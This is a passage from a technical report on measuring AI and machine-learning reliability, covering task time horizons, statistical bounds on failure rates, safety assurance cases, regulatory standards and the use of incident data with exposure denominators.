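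The prompt-robustness metric of Rabanser and colleagues would miss such failures. It measures sensitivity to phrasing by dividing accuracy after rewording by accuracy before, so an agent that fails on the same requests in every wording scores 1. Testers have to look for persistent failures separately, by checking which tasks fail in every version.

Murray and colleagues' result appears to conflict with the weak link between variants in *Humanity's First Exam*, probably because the two teams changed different things. A rewording that keeps the substance probably also keeps whatever triggers the bad behavior, while a new picture layout can remove the overlapping object that caused a miscount.

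### Time horizons

Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing 69 steps is 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

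A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the agent takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators time human experts on each task, run the agent six times, and fit a logistic curve that predicts success from task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the longest horizon of a public model at about 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

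Nobody would hand over a 27-hour task with an even chance of failure and no check, so the horizon at higher success rates matters more. The simplest way to estimate it assumes a constant failure rate $h$ per hour of human work and no recovery from mistakes. The chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then $e^{-ht}$, and the horizon at success rate $q$ is

$$t_q=t_{50}\,\frac{\ln(1/q)}{\ln 2}.$$

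With $t_{50}$ at 27 hours, this gives about 9 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%.

METR's estimated time horizons fall faster than the constant-rate formula predicts as the required success rate rises. For GPT-5, METR reported 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), while the formula would give 44 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's February 2026 estimates were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, while the formula would give 4.7 hours at 80%.

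The formula treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, but their difficulty varies. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, its chance of five successes in a row on one randomly chosen task of this length would be 34%. For an agent with a 50% chance of success on every such task, the chance would be 3%.

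Letting the failure rate vary between tasks brings the formula closer to the data. If the rates $h$ follow an exponential distribution, averaging $e^{-ht}$ over them gives $t_{50}/(t_{50}+t)$, by the same integral that Littlewood and Strigini used for a system with an unknown failure rate. Short tasks then fail more often than they would under a constant rate, because some of them are hard, and long tasks succeed more often, because some of them are easy.

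| GPT-5's horizon | Constant failure rate | Rate varies between tasks | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| At 80% | 44 minutes | 34 minutes | 25 minutes |
| At 99% | 2.0 minutes | 1.4 minutes | Not reported |

Even with a varying rate, the estimated 80% horizon is too long. If the newest models had the same ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons as GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. With the ratio for Opus 4.6, it would be about 2 hours. The 9 hours from the constant-rate formula is better read as an upper estimate.

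Horizon estimates are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was by then about 12 hours. The interval is wide because the older test suite had few very long tasks. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times, if as large as the differences between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, a 27-hour estimate could mean a horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

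METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons based on METR's data are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. The METR horizons in this comparison are extrapolated from another capability index, so the exact multiples are unreliable. A large gap is still plausible, since METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

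METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the zero-failure bound, an agent would have to complete about 300 tasks of one length without failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds on at least 99% of tasks of that length. The suite METR used for its earlier estimates has somewhat more than 100 tasks, spread over all lengths.

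## How measurements support an assurance claim

To decide whether a driverless train is safe to run, a regulator needs to know both its miss rate and how that rate relates to the harm the train could do. Engineers show this in an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. European safety engineers have relied on such cases for decades, according to Dong and colleagues, and UK regulation requires them for nuclear energy.

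### From the train to the test

Dong and colleagues write their cases as claims, arguments and evidence. An argument supports each claim with narrower claims, until evidence directly supports the narrowest ones. Each assumption in an argument becomes a side-claim that needs its own justification. The train door from the earlier fault tree is a short example.

| Claim | Support | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
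| The doors are acceptably safe | They trap a passenger in at most 2 of every million closings with someone in the doorway | That rate is acceptable, and no other harm matters |
| At most 2 in a million | The override causes at most 1, and a joint failure of vision model and pressure sensor at most 1 | Nothing else can trap a passenger |
| At most 1 in a million from the joint failure | The model misses at most 1 passenger in 100, and the sensor at most 1 in 10,000 | The two fail independently |
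| The model misses at most 1 in 100 | It missed nobody in 300 test closings | The closings are independent and typical of use, the labels are right, and the train runs the model that was tested |

The 300 closings support the last claim with 95% confidence. That percentage covers only the chance of a lucky sample, not the chance that the engineers forgot a way to trap a passenger or that the sensor tends to fail on the same people as the model. Running 3,000 closings would tighten the bound on the model's failure rate but leave the first three assumptions as doubtful as before.

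### The safety contract

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses the claim about a learned component as a contract. Let $A(x)$ mean that input $x$ satisfies the stated assumptions about the environment and the rest of the system, and $G(x)$ that the model's output for $x$ meets the stated guarantees. The strict contract is that $A(x)$ implies $G(x)$ for every input. Nobody can prove this for a realistic system, so the usable version sets a minimum probability, the acceptance criterion $AC$:

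$$\frac{\sum_{x:\,A(x)\text{ and }G(x)}p(x)}{\sum_{x:\,A(x)}p(x)}\ \ge\ AC.$$

The left side is 1 minus the failure rate among inputs that satisfy the assumptions. For the train's vision model, $AC$ is 0.99.

Guarantees need to be worded carefully. Burton's example, "detect a pedestrian in the road", doesn't specify what counts as a pedestrian, how distant or hidden a pedestrian the model has to detect, or how many consecutive misses the system can tolerate. A guarantee can limit consecutive errors as well as the average error rate. A limit on consecutive errors would rule out the runway-sign detector that, for one sign in ten, misses all 12 images.

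The contract does not apply when its assumptions are false, so an assurance case that assumes clear air also needs an argument that the car will not drive in fog. The National Academies point out that the program checking the conditions may use machine learning and make mistakes. Suppose 2% of trips are in fog, the check misses 5% of those trips, and the detector misses 30% of pedestrians in fog. Undetected fog then adds $0.02\times0.05\times0.3$, or 3 in 10,000, to the miss rate. That would exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000 even if the detector never missed anyone in clear air.

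### Why the measured rate differs from the rate in use

Testers measure a failure rate on a sample and use it as a proxy for the failure probability in the contract. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) traces the gap between the two to the model, the data, and the engineers' understanding of the task. Its example is a detector that is 99% accurate on a set of pedestrian images. That figure may hide problems in the model, such as badly calibrated confidence, and the images may be too few, wrongly labelled or unrepresentative.

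Errors in understanding the task are the hardest to find by testing. If nobody listed mobility scooters among the things a car will encounter, the test images can match the list exactly and still include no scooters. To find such omissions, someone has to observe the streets or study incidents involving similar cars.

### Discounting a traffic-sign result

Herd and Burton tried to put a number on this gap with subjective logic, a method for calculating with uncertain beliefs. An opinion about a claim consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures,

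$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

The 2 is a conventional weight for having no evidence. With this weight, each opinion corresponds to the beta distribution obtained from a uniform prior, so up to this point the method is ordinary Bayesian estimation in different notation.

The calculation is different when one opinion discounts another. Let $b'$ be the belief that a measurement deserves trust, and let $b$ and $d$ be the belief and disbelief in the opinion being discounted. The discounted opinion has belief $b'b$ and disbelief $b'd$, and the rest is uncertainty. The ratio of belief to disbelief stays the same, but the evidence has less weight.

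One example is a car that drives itself on motorways and has to return control to the driver at construction sites. A neural network found 470 of 480 construction signs in a German test set, a recall of 97.9%. In subjective logic, this result gives an opinion with belief 0.975, disbelief 0.021 and uncertainty 0.004.

The team then discounted this for calibration, using the Brier score. The squared errors on the 480 signs added up to 2.148. By the paper's formulas, the disbelief in the model's calibration is 2.148/482, or 0.0045, and the uncertainty is 2/482, or 0.0041. The printed uncertainty is instead 0.0002, roughly the result of dividing by all 12,629 test images. The paper also describes its intervals as 95% intervals, but they match 99% ones.

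| Opinion about recall | Uncertainty | Published interval | 95% interval, recalculated | 99% interval, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result alone | 0.004 | 95.6–99.1% | 96.2–98.9% | 95.6–99.1% |
| Discounted, with the published 0.0002 | 0.009 | 94–99.4% | 95.1–99.1% | 94.1–99.4% |
| Discounted, with 0.0041 | 0.013 | | 94.3–99.2% | 92.9–99.5% |

Herd and Burton conclude that a safety engineer should assume a recall of at most 94%. The conclusion still holds because the two errors happen to nearly cancel, and the corrected 95% interval starts at 94.3%.

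The squared errors also seem too low. When the network misclassifies a sign, it can give the right class a probability of at most 50%, so by the paper's definition each miss should add at least 0.25. Ten misses should therefore add at least 2.5, which is more than the total published for all 480 signs. The calculation may have used the network's confidence in the class it chose instead of the right class.

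The last discount is for data coverage, the share of listed combinations of conditions that occur in the dataset. Herd and Burton did not measure coverage but tried several values for it, and the interval's lower end fell to 91% at 99% coverage and to 70% at 90% coverage. High coverage is hard to reach. Their sample list of driving conditions, which includes time of day, road surface and rain, allows 960 full combinations, so 480 images could cover at most half of them, though some are impossible. Engineers can instead count combinations of only two or three conditions at a time, which far fewer images can cover.

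### Does the discount track real error?

Herd and Burton leave this question to future experiments, but there are reasons to expect problems with the discount. Calibration has no effect on how many signs a network has found. Suppose another network found the same 470 signs but was only 60% confident in every answer. Its recall would be identical, yet the discount would shrink the evidence from 480 signs to the equivalent of about ten. Poor calibration matters if the car uses the confidence scores to decide what to do, but in that case calibration needs its own requirement.

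The discount for coverage can be too large or too small. At 90% coverage, it treats the 480 signs as if they were about 16. If the untested conditions accounted for 10% of the signs a car meets, a simple bound would be tighter. The car would find between 96.2% and 98.9% of the signs in tested conditions and between none and all of the rest, so overall recall would be between about 87% and 99%. But coverage counts combinations of conditions, not how often they occur. If the untested tenth of the combinations included wet roads at dusk, and a third of the signs appeared in such conditions, recall could be below 70%.

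Researchers could test the method by removing some conditions from a large dataset, calculating the discounted interval from the remaining data, and checking whether it contained the recall on the full dataset. If 95% intervals contained that recall in about 95% of many trials with realistic omissions, engineers would have a reason to trust the discount.

Other ways of scoring confidence in a safety argument have similar problems. Herd and Burton describe one that lists the possible objections to a claim and counts how many the engineers have ruled out. If they have ruled out three of five, the score is 3/5, but this does not mean the claim has a 60% probability of being true. Another method uses a network of probabilities over five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Its designers acknowledge that choosing the starting values is problematic when they rest only on judgement.

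Scoring an assurance argument by multiplying the beliefs assigned to its steps discourages engineers from exposing hidden assumptions. Ten steps with a belief of 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. If engineers split every step in two to expose a hidden assumption, and reviewers again give each step 0.95, the score falls to 0.36 even though the argument has improved. A list of the assumptions, with a note on how much the failure rate would change if each were wrong, is more useful to reviewers than a single score for the whole case.

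### Adding prior evidence to failure-free tests

Engineers can combine prior knowledge with test results more defensibly if they claim to know very little beforehand. A full Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody has grounds to specify in such detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000", and uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

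Let $\theta$ be the belief that the failure rate $\lambda$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $L$ be the larger limit that the engineers want to claim. After $n$ tests without a failure, the least favourable prior puts the whole probability $\theta$ at exactly $\varepsilon$, the worst rate the belief allows. It puts the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $L$, where the claim is false but a run of successes is as likely as possible. This gives

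$$P(\lambda\le L\mid n\text{ successes})\ \ge\ \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-L)^n}.$$

Suppose the engineers want 95% confidence in a limit $L$ of 1 in 10,000, and $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 100,000.

| Prior belief that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 80% | about 17,300 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

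Without a prior, the zero-failure calculation requires about 30,000 tests, so a 90% prior belief reduces the number by almost three quarters. However, the two 95% figures differ in the same way as confidence and credible intervals.

Successful tests can raise the guaranteed confidence only if the prior concerns a stricter limit than the claim. If the engineers can say only that they are 90% sure the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, then $\varepsilon$ equals $L$, the two powers cancel, and the guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however many tests succeed. A single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the belief "at most 1 in 100,000" is compatible with a rate of exactly zero, which a failure would disprove. Engineers can avoid this by also stating a lowest plausible rate.

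The belief that a model meets the stricter limit of 1 failure in 100,000 needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for past projects would justify a belief of 11 in 12 that the next model meets it if ten earlier models all did, which would reduce the number of tests to about 6,100. But checking that those ten models met the limit would have taken about 300,000 failure-free tests each. Dong and colleagues suggest that robustness results and the operational profile could supply prior knowledge, but they also describe such knowledge as quite hard to gather for learned models. Their estimated failure rates were sometimes far below the measured test error, so a 90% belief based on those estimates would need other support.

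### Templates for the argument

Dong and colleagues offer templates for assurance cases, so engineers do not have to invent the structure of each one. The templates link the top claim, "the system is acceptably safe", to a bound on a classifier's failure rate. Because that top claim is vague, the templates replace it with "the system satisfies all its safety requirements" and add a side-claim that meeting those requirements makes the system safe enough.

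Several principles can support a claim that a system's level of risk is acceptable. British law expects operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, taking into account the cost of further reductions. French railways have to show that a new system is at least as safe as comparable existing ones. In the US, medical device manufacturers have to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Another principle compares the risk a system adds with the natural death rate of the group least likely to die. For learned systems, Dong and colleagues consider average human performance a promising benchmark.

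A fault tree then allocates part of the target to the object detector. The template divides the detector's job into classifying an object when it first comes into view, locating it, doing both in time, and tracking it afterwards. For classification, the final claim is that the failure rate is below a required bound with a stated confidence. The four steps of the cell-based assessment support this claim, and each modelling assumption becomes a side-claim that the engineers have to justify.

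The template defines an "input" as the frame in which an object first becomes large enough to recognise, so each object counts once, however long the camera films it. This removes the dependence between successive frames of one object, but not the dependence between different objects filmed in the same conditions, such as ten objects on the same dark street.

Only the classification branch of the detector's safety case is complete. The claims about location, timing, tracking, security and interpretability still have no supporting arguments, so most of the safety case remains to be written.

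### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448 covers harm from road-vehicle functions that perform inadequately even though nothing has broken. According to Burton, it requires quantitative acceptance criteria for every safety goal, and validation targets to show that the system meets them. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this to AI. According to its introduction, AI is used in too many different ways, and changes too quickly, for detailed product requirements, so the document gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, but the 2024 edition remains in force.

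European rules for AI in aviation are still proposals. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published draft specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which it presents as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In a summary of its work for a September conference, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal and a new draft of its guidance from June, but no second proposal.

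The US aviation regulator, the FAA, says in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. At the end of September 2026, the FAA's page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a technical report from June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing joint guidelines for both sides of the Atlantic, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In August 2025, they were aiming to publish the guidelines in June 2026.

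Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum. The Act relies on European standards for the technical detail, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

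NIST has taken a voluntary approach. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and was open for public comment until 6 October. It describes a four-stage method in which, as Pan and colleagues summarise it, an organisation states its objectives, builds evaluations for its own setting, carries out the measurements and then questions the resulting evidence. A narrower NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers benchmarks for language models and was open for comment until the end of March.

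| Document | Numbers required | Process required |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Acceptance criteria and validation targets for each safety goal | Tests and analysis to show that the system meets them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Project-specific targets, alongside qualitative arguments | An assurance argument, field data, re-approval after retraining |
| EASA's proposed framework | Performance appropriate to the intended function | Data management, human oversight, monitoring in use |
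| AI Act, Article 15 | Declared accuracy, with its metrics | Consistent performance throughout the system's life |
| NIST's evaluation framework (draft, voluntary) | None fixed | A four-stage evaluation designed by the organisation |

These documents mostly leave the choice of number to the manufacturer or the provider. Two carmakers could both follow ISO 21448 with acceptance criteria ten times apart, so a buyer can learn little about the failure rate from a certificate of conformity without also seeing the criterion. The documents are more specific about process. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that the National Academies describe, requires evidence and reasoning for each safety claim. EASA wants the effort to match the risk. A software tool may need no approval if somebody independently verifies all its output, but it needs approval if people rely on that output unchecked.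 The agency also warns authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether that person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

### When evidence expires

A test result applies to one configuration in one environment, so Pan and colleagues want engineers to document every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. For example, a new model version may cause a language-model agent that handles refunds to fail on requests that the old version handled. An extra line in the prompt asking for brevity may lead the agent to skip a confirmation. If the payment tool starts returning amounts in cents instead of dollars, an agent that passed every test could refund a hundred times too much, even with the same model and prompt.

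When a system changes, engineers need to check which parts of the assurance argument the change affects. If the railway replaces the camera on its train doors, the evidence about the vision model no longer applies, but the evidence about the pressure sensor remains valid. Engineers also need to recheck the assumption that the two fail independently, because the new camera might share a power supply with the sensor.

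For a model that always gives the same output for the same input, a comparison with the old version can save some testing. On any input where the two versions agree, either both fail or neither does. If they disagree on a share $D$ of the inputs in use, then

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}\le\lambda_{\text{old}}+D.$$

If the old version fails on at most 5 inputs in 10,000 and the two versions disagree on 1 in 1,000, the new version fails on at most 15 in 10,000. Engineers can measure the disagreement rate $D$ without labels, so they can use large amounts of recorded data. The bound is less useful for language models, because two versions can word the same correct answer differently.

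Evidence can also become outdated without anyone changing the system. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging model trained on patients at a university hospital and then used on military veterans or people in rural areas, among whom cases that were rare in training may be common. New kinds of object also appear within the stated operating domain. Developers have to collect examples of them and retrain the model, which makes the earlier test results outdated.

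Frequent updates limit what field data can show. If a company updates its agent every week and the agent handles 2,000 tasks between updates, the data on one version cannot support a claim of a failure rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, even if no task fails. Some agents now change their own memory or settings as they work. Pan and colleagues would treat every change that such a system keeps as a repair, with a version number, independent tests, and a comparison of failures before and after. They would also require a person to confirm any consequential change.

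### Incidents need a denominator

That comparison requires a record of exposure, meaning how much the system did while the failures occurred. Suppose an agent caused 10 wrong refunds in 10,000 requests in March and 20 in 40,000 requests in April. Its failure rate halved, from 0.1% to 0.05%, even though the number of wrong refunds doubled.

Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with reports from companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The event they study is a disengagement, which occurs when the car leaves autonomous mode. The mileages below are calculated from their counts and rates, and the ranges from their standard errors.

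| Company | Disengagements | Miles driven, roughly | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,700,000 | 0.083 | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,280,000 | 0.120 | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 | −13.6% (−20.4% to −6.2%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |

Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many, but its rate was seven times as high.

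The monthly changes come from a model in which the expected number of disengagements is proportional to the miles driven, and the rate per mile changes by a constant percentage each month. If disengagements occurred independently, the monthly counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The variance of Waymo's counts was about twice that, so Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error of Waymo's estimated monthly change by 1.4, the square root of 2. Waymo's apparent improvement was borderline significant before the correction and clearly not significant after it. They recommend that Waymo keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. The data for Cruise and Pony AI do show a decline in disengagements per mile.

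A lower disengagement rate does not necessarily mean safer cars. The count omits cases where a car overlooks a cyclist and nobody takes over, and it rises when a cautious safety driver intervenes early. A company could also lower its rate by choosing easier roads. Crashes are closer to what the public cares about, but they are rarer. If a fleet drives a million miles without a crash, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its crash rate is below about three per million miles.

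For agents, the exposure could be hours of work or the number of tool calls. Pan and colleagues found no public field records that combine such exposure with failures, software versions and permissions. Collections of incident reports can show how agents fail, but not how often. To measure how often its agent issues wrong refunds, a company has to record every refund and check a random sample of those that seemed correct, since some errors will have gone unnoticed.
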